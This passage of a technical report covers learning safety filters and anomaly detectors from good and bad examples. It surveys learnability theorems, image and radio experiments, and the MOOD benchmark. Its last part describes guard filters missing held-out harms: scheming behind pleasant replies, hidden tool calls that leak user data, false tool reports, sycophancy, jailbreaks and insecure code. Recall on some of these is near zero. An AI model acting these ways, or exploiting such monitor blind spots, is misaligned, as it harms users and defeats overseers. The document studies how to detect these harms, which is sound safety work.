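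They prove that an algorithm that could do this for every pair of families could also identify every family from one-sided examples, which is impossible. For example, let $K$ be all the whole numbers, and suppose the harmful set is either all the even numbers plus the numbers from 1 to some limit, or every whole number. The adversary starts by showing only even numbers as harmful. Infinitely many odd numbers might be safe, so the learner must eventually offer one, say 7. The adversary then shows 1 to 7 as harmful, and does the same each time the learner offers a larger odd number. If the learner eventually stops offering numbers, it fails because infinitely many safe ones remain. If it never stops, the adversary ends up showing every number as harmful, and the learner fails because it kept offering numbers when none were safe.

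In this model, a string labeled as a member of $K$ may later turn out to belong to $H$ as well, so no example is ever certified harmless. The learner therefore gets only positive examples of the harmful set, as in Gold's game with the labels swapped. This resembles pretraining on web text more than training on prompts that reviewers have cleared. The model also allows harmful sets to have any structure, and the learner fails if it keeps making mistakes, however rarely.

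Anastasopoulos and colleagues also show that the learner can succeed if every candidate for $K$ has infinitely many members outside every candidate for $H$. The learner can then assume the smallest plausible valid set and the largest plausible harmful set, and answer with members of the first that are not in the second. In the example, meeting this condition requires dropping the possibility that every number is harmful. The researchers conclude that narrow definitions of harm, such as "all strings containing the word bomb", are more manageable. That is true, but such narrow definitions leave out most of what developers worry about, including nearly all unseen harms.

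Some of the difficulty in such models comes from requiring mistakes to stop. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let a generator make mistakes forever as long as their share stays below a limit. A generator can then handle some families that it couldn't before, even if the share of mistakes has to shrink to zero. Yet for any positive error rate, there is a family that a generator can handle at that rate but at no lower one, and for some families the adversary can keep the generator from ever producing a correct output. These theorems concern ordinary generation, with no harmful set to avoid.

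### A case where bad examples are enough

Bad examples alone can work very well when they are drawn at random and the harmful inputs form a simple shape. Suppose two numbers describe each input, and the harmful inputs fill a rectangle whose sides are parallel to the axes. The learner finds the smallest such rectangle that contains all its bad examples, and blocks every input inside it. The true rectangle also contains all the examples, so the learner's rectangle lies within it. The learner therefore never blocks a harmless input, and it can miss only harmful inputs near the edges of the true rectangle.

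To see how many it misses, draw a strip along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, just wide enough to hold a share $\varepsilon/4$ of harmful cases. If every strip contains at least one example, the learner's rectangle reaches into all four, and it misses at most a share $\varepsilon$ of harmful cases. The chance that $m$ independent examples all avoid a given strip is $(1-\varepsilon/4)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m/4}$. With four strips, the chance that any stays empty is at most $4e^{-\varepsilon m/4}$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

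$$m \ge \frac{4}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ the bound is about 351, so with 351 random bad examples there is at least a 95% chance that the filter catches at least 95% of harmful cases, with no false alarms. With 20 features instead of two, the box has 40 sides and the same argument gives about 5,350 examples, which is still modest.

The guarantee covers only harms drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, because $\varepsilon$ measures misses on that distribution. Suppose the true rectangle runs from 0 to 10 on the first feature, but the developer collected examples only from the part between 0 and 6. More examples from that part will make the learner's rectangle fit it more closely, but the rectangle will never extend past 6. If 30% of the harms in actual use lie between 6 and 10, the filter's recall can't exceed 70%, even with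 a million training examples.

Whether false alarms are avoided depends on the shape. If the bad examples on the flat map from the first section came from both harmful discs, around (3, 3) and (7, 8), the smallest rectangle around those examples would also cover nearly all the harmless inputs.

Swapping the labels gives the same guarantee for the other error. If the *acceptable* inputs fill a rectangle, the smallest rectangle containing the good examples never lets a harmful input through, and it blocks few acceptable inputs of the kinds seen in training. Whether good or bad examples work better here depends on which set of inputs has the simpler shape.

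### Estimating how many harms are of unseen kinds

A developer who doesn't know the shape of the harmful set can still estimate how often unseen kinds of harm will occur. Suppose a company has sorted 1,000 incidents into kinds, and 60 of those kinds have appeared exactly once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next incident has about a 6% chance (60/1,000) of being a new kind.

This is because exactly 60 of the 1,000 incidents are of a kind that doesn't occur among the other 999. An incident picked at random therefore has a 6% chance of being unlike all the rest. If all the incidents are independent draws from the same source, the next one should have about the same chance of being new. A filter that caught every known kind and passed everything else would then have a recall of about 94%.

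The estimate doesn't measure how many kinds are missing or how bad they are. The 6% could come from three unseen kinds or three thousand, and they could include the worst ones. The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the incidents. Broader categories lower it because fewer kinds have only one incident, but they may not make the filter any better.

Adversaries break the assumption that future incidents resemble past ones, because they look for kinds of harm that the filter misses. If half the harmful traffic comes from people who have found a new kind, and the other half still follows the old pattern, then about 53% of incidents are new, not 6%. Changes over time also break the assumption. Before an assistant can call tools, no incident can involve a false report about one, so the old incidents can't show how common such reports will be. And if the company finds incidents mainly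 through its own filter, the kinds that the filter misses will rarely enter the log, and the estimate will be too low.

### Can a system recognize what it has never seen?

A developer who expects unseen kinds of bad behavior might add a novelty detector to flag unfamiliar inputs for review, a task researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The detector trains only on familiar inputs, but in use it also receives inputs from an unknown distribution. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when such a detector can get close to the lowest possible error, whatever that unknown distribution is.

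Training on familiar inputs alone can't guarantee the best detector if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors when all the traffic is familiar, and one that rejects everything makes none when all the traffic is unfamiliar. Where the two kinds look alike, no detector can avoid errors in both cases. The best choice depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that. This result applies to any harm that looks like ordinary traffic in the features the detector measures.

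Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, the task remains impossible, under mild conditions, for classifiers with finite VC dimension that can accept infinitely many inputs. VC dimension measures the flexibility of a set of classifiers as the size of the largest group of points they can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that enough data will lead to a good classifier, but here it doesn't. For standard fully connected neural networks, the task without overlap is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different settings need different methods.

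Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find more room for success by separating two standards. Under uniform learnability, one sample size is enough for every distribution that the learner might face. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner reaches any desired accuracy on each distribution after finitely many examples, but some distributions may need far more than others. Their results depend on what the learner can assume:

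| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable non-uniformly? | Learnable uniformly? |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and one group has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
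| As in the previous row, and familiar inputs also have a density | Yes | No |

The first row holds even for very simple classifiers. Consider those that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. They have a VC dimension of only 1, but a learner that sees only accepted numbers can never work out which one is forbidden. Garov and Chaudhuri use this class to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable. (A single bad example would settle the matter at once. Good examples alone are at their weakest when the harm is a small exception in a large acceptable region.)

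If there is a gap of known size $\tau$, their method draws a ball of radius $\tau$ around each familiar example and accepts only what falls inside a ball. Like the tightest rectangle, it never accepts anything it should reject, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. But it can need an enormous number of examples. Covering a square with sides of length 1 takes at least 32 balls of radius 0.1, while covering a 20-dimensional cube with the same side length takes at least $3.8 \times 10^{21}$. Real data usually fill far less of the space than a whole cube does. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties and aren't worst cases.

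### From worst cases to pretrained models

Gold's theorem implies that every learner fails on some target in certain families, but that target may not be one anybody cares about. Cognitive scientists have argued for decades about what the theorem shows, because children seem to learn their language without much correction. Many took it as a precise version of the argument that children must have innate knowledge specific to language (Johnson, 2004). The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion, that a successful learner must favor some candidates over others. It doesn't establish where that preference comes from.

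A pretrained model already has such preferences. In Gold's family, "exactly these 312 prompts are harmful" and "requests for help with poisoning someone" are equally serious candidates. A model that has read a great deal of human writing will probably strongly favor the second, and could extend it correctly to requests it has never seen. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, but no theorem guarantees that the model's preferences match what developers mean by harm. The filter that passed the false playlist report also started from a pretrained model, and it still learned a rule that fitted the labels but was not the intended one.

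How the examples were chosen matters too. If half of all harmful prompts were in languages other than English, a random sample of 20 would be entirely in English only about one time in a million. A learner that sees 20 English examples and assumes they were drawn at random can therefore conclude that harmful prompts in other languages are rare, which helps it avoid false alarms. But if the examples are all in English only because the people who collected them spoke no other language, the same inference misleads the learner.

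The positive theorems need just as much caution. Real inputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and, strictly speaking, Gold's obstacle disappears. A learner could guess that the harmful set is exactly the bad examples it has seen so far, but it would be right only after seeing every harmful input. For a filter that has to work after a million examples, the useful evidence comes from experiments that leave whole kinds of cases out of training.

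## Image and sensor experiments with unseen classes

Researchers who study anomaly detection have run experiments of this kind for years, mostly on images. They choose one class as "normal", train a detector, and test it on classes missing from the training data, which count as "anomalies". In this report's terms, a normal case is a good example, and an anomaly labeled for training is a bad example. People agree on whether a picture shows a boot, so errors are easy to count. The best-known results date from 2015 to 2022 and come from networks much smaller than current ones. The scores are out of date, but some of the patterns behind them matter for safety filters.

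### From good examples to a few bad ones

Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out to find a simple region that a new normal case would fall outside with at most a chosen probability $\nu$. Their method, the one-class support vector machine, maps each training case $x_i$ to a point $\Phi(x_i)$ in a feature space. It then looks for a direction $w$ and a cutoff $\rho$ that solve

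$$\min_{w,\xi,\rho}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i-\rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0.$$

A case counts as normal if $w\cdot\Phi(x)$ is at least $\rho$, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which training case $i$ falls short of $\rho$. The first and last terms push the boundary away from the origin and toward the data. The middle term penalizes every training case left outside the boundary, and a smaller $\nu$ increases the penalty. With $\nu = 0.05$, at most 5% of the training cases can fall outside.

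This method depends on features that somebody chose in advance. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, trained a neural network to produce the features instead. Their method, Deep SVDD, fixes a point $c$ in the network's output space and trains the network $\phi$ to send normal cases close to it:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2.$$

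The distance from $c$ is then the anomaly score. If the network learns what normal cases have in common, a case without those features should land far from $c$. The objective doesn't guarantee this, because a network that mapped every input to $c$ would minimize it perfectly and detect nothing. Practical versions therefore need restrictions that rule out this solution.

Neither method uses bad examples. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) adds them to Deep SVDD, and the result is called Deep SAD. With $m$ labeled anomalies $\tilde{x}_j$, and a constant $\eta$ that sets how much they count, the objective becomes

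$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2+\frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\|\phi(\tilde{x}_j)-c\|^2}.$$

The first term still pulls normal cases toward the center, and the second pushes labeled anomalies away from it. The anomalies don't have to end up near one another, which suits a category as varied as "everything that isn't normal". Without labeled anomalies, the second term disappears and the method is the same as Deep SVDD.

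Labeling a few known harms might make Deep SAD worse at detecting harms of a different kind, even though the method keeps the boundary around good examples and also learns from bad ones.

### One kind of attack in the training data

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, trained one detector on normal data alone and another on the same normal data plus a single class of anomalies. They measured each detector's recall separately on that class and on every class they had held out. They set both detectors' thresholds to give a false alarm rate of 5% on normal data, so any difference in recall comes from how the detectors rank cases and not from one being stricter.

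One of the datasets consists of real measurements of a cellular radio band, each recording signal strength over 125 time steps and 128 frequencies. It covers normal use and four kinds of attack: two narrowband and two wideband, one with an obstacle in the signal's path and one without. Deep SVDD was trained on 20,000 normal measurements alone, and Deep SAD was trained on those plus 2,000 measurements of one attack. The table gives recall for Deep SVDD and for Deep SAD with two different choices of training attack.

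| Attack in the test | No attacks in training | Trained on narrowband (10 ms) | Trained on wideband (no obstacle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband (10 ms) | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband (5 ms) | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband (obstacle) | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband (no obstacle) | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Adding narrowband attacks to the training data raised the detector's recall on both narrowband kinds from almost zero to over 90%. But it then missed at least half of the wideband attacks, though it had caught nearly all of them when trained without any attacks. A developer who tested only on narrowband attacks would not have noticed this decline.

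Training on a wideband attack did not harm the detector in this way, but it hardly helped. The detector already caught wideband attacks, and after this training it still missed nearly all the narrowband ones.

Ye and colleagues compared two methods that use only good examples with four that also use bad ones. Methods other than Deep SAD also did worse when trained on bad examples. An autoencoder, for example, learns to compress and reconstruct normal data, and flags data it reconstructs poorly as anomalous. When trained only on normal measurements, it detected 89% of the wideband attacks with an obstacle. Two versions also trained on narrowband attacks detected only 54% and 47%.

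### Shirts, sneakers or both

The same study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray images of clothing in ten classes. The training data had 6,000 images of tops, which counted as normal, plus 600 bad examples that were either all shirts or all sneakers. The researchers also trained with both kinds of bad example in varying proportions. The last column of the table shows results for equal weights, and an asterisk marks a class that the detector had trained on.

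| Class in the test | No bad examples | Shirts | Sneakers | Shirts and sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71%* | 11% | 69%* |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trouser | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100%* | 100%* |

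Training on shirts, which look much like tops, resembled the narrowband case. The detector learned to catch pullovers and coats, which it had not been trained on, but its recall on boots fell from 92% to 29%. Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, helped it catch sandals, boots and bags and had little effect on most other classes.

Using both kinds of bad example was better than using either alone. Average recall on the seven classes that were in neither training set was 35% with no bad examples, 44% with shirts, 50% with sneakers and 66% with both. Adding sneakers also prevented most of the damage that shirts alone had done to recall on boots. But recall on trousers fell from 32% to 5%, and it stayed at 10% or below when the researchers changed the mix to nine parts shirts or nine parts sneakers.

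So even the narrow set of shirts improved the average. The average may be the wrong measure for safety, since catching two more kinds of harm doesn't make up for newly missing a serious one. Still, the narrow bad examples transferred very well to unseen kinds that resembled them, so these results don't support the view that such examples are useless for unseen kinds.

### Why similar bad examples changed more

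Ye and colleagues suggest that bad examples close to the normal data force large changes in how the detector scores everything, while distant ones don't. They call this only a likely explanation, but it fits Deep SAD's objective. A labeled anomaly at distance $d$ from the center adds a penalty proportional to $1/d^2$, so the push away from the center is proportional to $1/d^3$. That push is 64 times weaker at a distance of 2 than at a distance of 0.5.

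When narrowband attacks are used as bad examples, they start out very close to the normal measurements, as the 3% recall shows. The penalty on them is therefore strong, and the network has to reorganize its features to separate them. Because the training data contains no wideband attacks, nothing in the objective preserves the features that used to distinguish those attacks. When wideband attacks are used as bad examples instead, they are already far from the center, so the penalty is tiny and the network changes little. Two of the other methods in the study also have penalties that weaken with distance.

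On the flat map from the first section, adding bad examples right beside the good ones seems to move a detector some of the way from the circle around the good examples toward the line, which accepts everything on its harmless side.

The pixel similarity that Ye and colleagues measured doesn't predict the losses very precisely. By that measure, bags and dresses are equally close to shirts, but training on shirts raised recall on dresses and lowered it on bags. The effects would also have been hard for a developer to guess in a third dataset, of satellite images, where the normal class was very damp grey soil. Training on damp grey soil raised recall on red soil from 67% to 92% but cut recall on soil with vegetation stubble from 40% to 19%.

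The study also includes a theorem on how many test cases a developer needs to estimate the change in recall. The number scales roughly with the inverse square of the share of anomalies in the test data, so if anomalies make up 1% of the data instead of 10%, the developer needs about a hundred times as many cases. The theorem assumes that these anomalies are a representative sample of those the detector will encounter in use. Developers have no such sample for harms that nobody has collected examples of, so they can't measure a loss of recall on them.

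### A detector that learned "blue"

A later experiment shows more directly what a network can learn from a narrow set of examples. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) used handwritten digits in seven colors. Any red digit was normal, and so was a one in any color. Everything else, such as a green seven, was an anomaly.

They trained one classifier to separate normal digits from handwritten letters in the same range of colors. It reached an AUROC of 98%, although the letters were bad examples only in a loose sense, since the test contained no letters. Another classifier, trained on genuine anomalies but only the blue ones, reached 75%. Deep SVDD, which uses no bad examples, averaged 77% across seven set-ups of this type, so training with only the blue anomalies may have worked about as well as training with no bad examples.

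The researchers then trained an image generator to alter an anomaly until the classifier scored it as normal. When the classifier had been trained on letters, the generator turned anomalies red or into ones, the two ways a digit can actually be normal. When the classifier had been trained on blue anomalies, the generator roughly succeeded with a blue zero but failed with a cyan five and a yellow eight. The researchers conclude that this classifier had become biased toward treating blue as the sign of an anomaly.

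A narrow rule about blue digits and the intended rule both fit the training data, the same problem as with the harmful examples that all happened to be in English, and more blue digits would not have helped. The letters resembled the real anomalies less, but they worked better because they varied in color as well as shape. This is one experiment on an artificial dataset, in which a single color represents all the ways a collection of bad examples could be narrow.

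### Random pictures as bad examples

The letters in that experiment are a case of outlier exposure, a method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They start from an ordinary classifier and use its confidence as the score, so that an input is suspicious if no known class gets a high probability. Then they continue training on a large, varied collection of unrelated data and teach the classifier to be unsure about it. If $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $y$, the objective is

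$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[H(\mathcal{U};f(x'))\big].$$

The first term is the usual training loss on known classes. In the second, $x'$ is an outlier, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over all classes, and the cross-entropy $H$ is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly. With ten classes, an outlier should ideally get 10% for each. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and didn't tune it to the test anomalies, which came from different datasets than the training outliers.

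Training against outliers cut the false alarm rate at 95% recall from 34.9% to 9.5% for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 66.3% to 14.0% on a harder set with 200 classes. The outliers didn't have to resemble the anomalies. A classifier of house numbers got better at flagging emojis after training against photographs of natural scenes.

Outlier exposure also helped where learning from good examples alone had failed. The researchers trained a model on CIFAR-10 photographs to estimate how probable any image is, expecting anomalies to get low probabilities. But the model gave pictures of house numbers higher probabilities than the photographs it had trained on. Its AUROC on them was 15.8%, far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Outlier exposure raised this to 75.8%, although the model still wrongly flagged 87% of normal images when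 set to catch 95% of the house numbers.

The choice of outliers mattered a good deal. When the outliers were normal images with added noise, the classifier learned to detect only that noise. Exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10 classes of outliers gave an average precision score of 78.5%. Using 30 classes raised it to 85.1%, and using 50 added almost nothing more. The method hardly helped when there were many known classes and only ten outlier classes. Giving extra weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of plain noise. Ye and colleagues found a similar but larger effect with shirts.

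### How few outliers are enough?

In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues tested how much of this data the detectors needed. They treated each of 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, as normal in turn and the other 29 as anomalies. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the normal class from just 64 random photographs, none of them from the 30 test classes, outperformed the best earlier methods.

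For example, sixty-four pictures can show only a small fraction of the things that aren't airplanes. Ruff and colleagues proposed that each photograph is informative because its structure at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout, gives many separate clues about what a normal image isn't. To test this, they blurred the outliers to remove fine detail, and detection performance dropped quickly even with slight blurring.

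Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) extended the work in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, and one of their findings seems to contradict the lesson about diversity. When they drew all the outliers from a single class that did not appear in the test, a classifier trained only to tell automobiles from beavers was a competitive detector of things that aren't automobiles. Adding more classes still improved results, but much less than the clothing and radio data would suggest.

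The most likely reason for the difference is that color photographs of beavers vary far more than 600 small gray images of shirts. Beavers are also easy to tell from cars, so they are more like the sneakers than the shirts. Liznerski and colleagues found something similar when they used only one outlier image and searched for the best and worst choices. For an ordinary classifier on ten ImageNet classes, the best single outlier gave an average AUROC of 75.5% and the worst gave 26.3%. Images with colors like those of the normal class were more common among the worst.

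But outliers close to the normal data can also help. Hendrycks and colleagues significantly improved detection in their text experiments by making the outliers look more like the normal text, because otherwise the network could tell the two apart by some trivial cue. Near outliers seem to be helpful when they are numerous and varied, and risky when they are few or all of one kind.

Keeping normal data in a compact cluster, as Deep SAD does, still helped when outliers were scarce. Liznerski and colleagues compared ordinary classification with hypersphere classification, a variant of Deep SAD. On ImageNet, hypersphere classification did better with fewer than about 32 outliers, and ordinary classification did slightly better with more.

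The same paper identifies two situations in which random pictures help less, and both resemble situations in safety work. First, detectors needed more random pictures when the normal class was itself a mixture of many classes, and acceptable conversation is extremely varied. Second, random pictures made little difference when anomalies were subtle. On photographs of manufactured parts, where a normal screw and a defective one may differ by a scratch, hypersphere classification with random pictures scored about 70%, while specialized methods scored around 99%. Pictures of cats do little to help a detector recognize scratches on screws, and random harmful prompts may do as little to help it recognize a false tool report.

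### Better classifiers and broader features

Another approach is to leave the training examples alone and change how a classifier with many known classes treats unfamiliar inputs. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, did this with OpenMax. A standard network ends by converting its scores for the known classes into probabilities that add up to 1, so some known class always wins. OpenMax adds an "unknown" class in four steps:

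1. For each known class, average the network's score vectors over the training images that it classified correctly.
2. Fit a curve to the largest distances between those images and the average. The curve turns the distance of a new image into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.
3. For a new image, reduce the scores of its ten leading classes according to these probabilities, and give the amount removed to "unknown".
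4. Convert all the scores into probabilities, and reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is too low.

Suppose a network with two classes gives an image scores of 5 and 1. The usual conversion to probabilities gives the first class 98%. If the image is so far from that class's average that OpenMax moves 70% of the class's score to "unknown", the scores become 1.5 and 1 for the two classes and 3.5 for "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is then 82%, and OpenMax rejects the image.

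Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a 1,000-class network using 80,000 images, including 15,000 from unseen classes and 15,000 synthetic images designed to fool networks. OpenMax classified 3,450 more images correctly than a simple cutoff on the network's usual probabilities. They also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only as measured in the network's own score space. An unfamiliar kind of shark produces scores much like those of a known shark, so OpenMax will probably accept it.

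Vaze and colleagues later found that training an ordinary classifier better gave much of the benefit of specialized methods. Across the standard benchmarks, a classifier's accuracy on known classes correlated at 0.95 with its AUROC at recognizing unknown ones. On ImageNet, with many different network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that didn't. When they trained a plain classifier longer, with more varied versions of its images, and used its largest raw score to detect unknowns, it beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks.

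The number of classes may explain why this result differs from that of the radio experiment, in which a detector became nearly perfect on the attack it knew and much worse on others. The classifiers that Vaze and colleagues studied had to tell many classes apart, up to 1,000 of them, which requires many different features, and some of those features will probably be unusual in an image of an unknown class. A detector that only has to separate normal signals from one attack can manage with very few features. If this is the reason, high accuracy at choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" is weaker evidence about unseen harms than high accuracy at choosing among a thousand classes is about unseen objects.

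Pretraining is a more powerful source of varied features. Liznerski and colleagues tried CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions, and gave it no training examples for the task. They compared how well an image matched a description such as "a photo of a cat" with how well it matched "a photo of something". On CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 98.5%, higher than that of any method they tested that was trained from scratch with outliers. On 200 species of birds it was 97.1%, against 84.1% for the best of those methods. On handwritten digits it was only 59.0%, little better than guessing.

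CLIP's training data very likely included many cats, trucks and birds, so these classes were unseen only in that nobody had labeled them for the task. The same is true of a safety filter built on a large language model, whose training data covers far more kinds of misconduct than its developers have labeled. The results on digits suggest that what a model learns from such data can be limited for some classes.

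### Benchmarks in 2026

Recent benchmarks deliberately limit the kinds of bad examples used in training. *IMPACT* (2026), on anomalies in time series, has a "general" setting, in which labeled anomalies come from every class, and a "hard" setting, with ten labeled anomalies from a single class. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains detectors of industrial defects on many normal samples and a few defects of selected kinds. All the defects in the test are of other kinds.

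*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026) studies anomalies in networks of linked records. It starts from the premise that a detector trained on one class of anomaly can recognize an unseen class "only as a departure from normality". Its method therefore focuses on modeling what is normal, and on some datasets it also generates artificial anomalies to cover a wider range than the labeled class does.

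That premise is too strong as a general rule. Training Deep SAD on shirts as example anomalies helped it detect pullovers and coats, which it had mostly missed when it modeled only normal data. The premise fits boots and trousers better. It is also a rationale for a design rather than a measurement, so it should add little support to the 2021 result. Ye and colleagues used small networks without broad pretraining, so we can't infer from their figures how large the losses would be in a current model.

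### From pictures to conduct

In the image experiments, the correct label depends only on the input, so better features can in principle always improve the result. A picture of a boot shows a boot no matter who took it or what happened before. The harm in a sentence, however, depends on the speaker and the situation. "I know where you live" may come from a courier or a stalker. "Your playlist is ready" is a good reply if the tool worked and a false report if it failed. A filter that receives only those words has to give them the same score in both cases, whatever examples it learned from.

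In the playlist case, giving the filter the whole conversation provides the missing information, although the harm is then about as subtle as the scratch on the screw. In other cases, the conversation doesn't contain the relevant fact, such as whether someone asking how to unlock a phone owns it.

These experiments also differ from safety filtering in that flagging an unseen class is always correct, because "anomalous" means "not normal". A safety filter will also meet unfamiliar inputs that are harmless, like the Swahili conversations in the first section, which it should let through. High scores in vision therefore show how well a system detects novelty, but not how well it can recognize harm.

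This affects outlier exposure in particular. Almost any random photograph can serve as an example of something that isn't an airplane, but random text is a poor source of examples of bad behavior because almost all of it is harmless. A filter trained to treat random text as bad would learn to flag whatever is off topic. This could suit a bank's customer service assistant, where only a few kinds of conversation are acceptable, but in a general assistant it would block much of what people want. The nearest equivalent for a general assistant is a collection of bad examples that vary as much as possible in topic, language, length and type of harm, which is much harder to get than random photographs.

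The damage from narrow bad examples is more likely to carry over, because it isn't specific to pictures. It appeared with radio signals as well as pictures of clothing, and it can arise whenever one network uses shared features to score several kinds of harm. Broad pretraining may well reduce it in language models. A developer can check for it by training a filter with and without a new batch of bad examples and comparing recall on each kind of harm, including those the filter already caught.

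## Safety filters tested on kinds of harm left out of their training

For safety filters built on language models, the most direct experiment of this type is the one that supplied the playlist conversation. Feng and colleagues, who call their benchmark MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"), trained their own filters on data that deliberately leaves out seven known harms. They did this instead of testing filters that companies already deploy, because those have trained on so many safety examples that a researcher would first have to discover several harms their developers had missed. The developers would then add those harms to the next version's training data, and the benchmark would soon be out of date.

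### How the benchmark leaves harms out

The training data starts from prompts in HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations between people and AI assistants. One language model wrote replies with a requested level of harmful intent. Another scored how harmful each reply actually was, and the scores determined whether each conversation was labeled safe or unsafe. This gave 85,164 conversations. Each filter is a pretrained model with a classifier on top, trained to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones.

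The pretraining data probably included text about all seven harms. Feng and colleagues argue that the test is still valid because a filter learns which behavior counts as unsafe mainly from its later training. The last column of the table gives the recall of a filter built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters.

| Held-out harm | What the assistant does | Conversations | Recall |
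|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | Nudges users toward choices that hurt them | 1,499 | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters users instead of telling them the truth | 2,203 | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised | 583 | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Writes down a hidden harmful plan, then replies pleasantly | 1,006 | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool calls | Uses a tool against the user's interests and conceals it | 1,488 | 2.8% |
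| False tool reports | Invents a tool, or reports success after an error | 1,458 | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 1,998 | 0.0% |

At its chosen threshold, the filter flags 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar type, so the threshold depends on about 22 conversations. The filter caught 90.8% of known harms at this threshold.

Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8%, but that average includes harms the filter was trained on. For the seven held-out harms alone, average recall was 31.3%. The filter averaged 54% on four of these and about 1% on the other three. A different choice of held-out harms could have given a very different average, so the figures for individual harms are more informative.

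To check that the harms were absent from the training data, the researchers had a language model search samples of the data for each one. For each of six harms, it found matches in at most 2.9% of the filter's training conversations, but for controlling replies it found matches in 7.8%. The researchers attributed most of the matches to mistakes by the checking model. Still, the filter also caught controlling replies more often than any other harm, so they may have been less new to it than the rest. In one example, a user asks how to return an item without a receipt, and the assistant suggests lying and making a scene, which is close to ordinary bad advice.

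### Why the filter passed bad tool calls

Feng and colleagues think the filter associated tool calls with safety because the tool calls in its training data always succeeded. Its low recall on hidden tool calls fits this explanation. In one conversation with a hidden tool call, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant first emails the user's profile and chat history to someone else.

A simpler explanation is that the filter may have learned to look for alarming language. It would then pass the tool calls without having learned anything specific about tools. This would also explain why it caught none of the insecure code conversations, which contain no tool calls. In a typical one, the user asks for a function in a car maintenance app, and the assistant supplies code that pastes whatever the app's users type straight into a database command. Nothing in the wording is hostile, crude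 or alarming.

One result favors the researchers' explanation. When they added the hidden tool calls to the training data, labeled unsafe, recall on false tool reports rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. These examples contradict the rule that tool calls are safe. But the filter still missed more than 70% of the false reports, so contradicting that rule was not enough to teach the filter to catch them reliably.

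### Adding novelty detectors

Feng and colleagues then tried to catch unseen harms by how unfamiliar they look. One of their detectors uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. They trained a model to predict safe conversations, so a high score means that a conversation reads unlike those. The other is the Mahalanobis detector from the first section. It takes the filter's internal activations $h$ at the last token of a conversation and computes

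$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of these activations over the safe training conversations and $\Sigma$ describes their spread. Moving away from the average in a direction where safe conversations vary little adds more distance than moving the same amount where they vary a lot.

The combined score is the filter's own score plus a multiple of the detector's:

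$$S_{\text{combined}}(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

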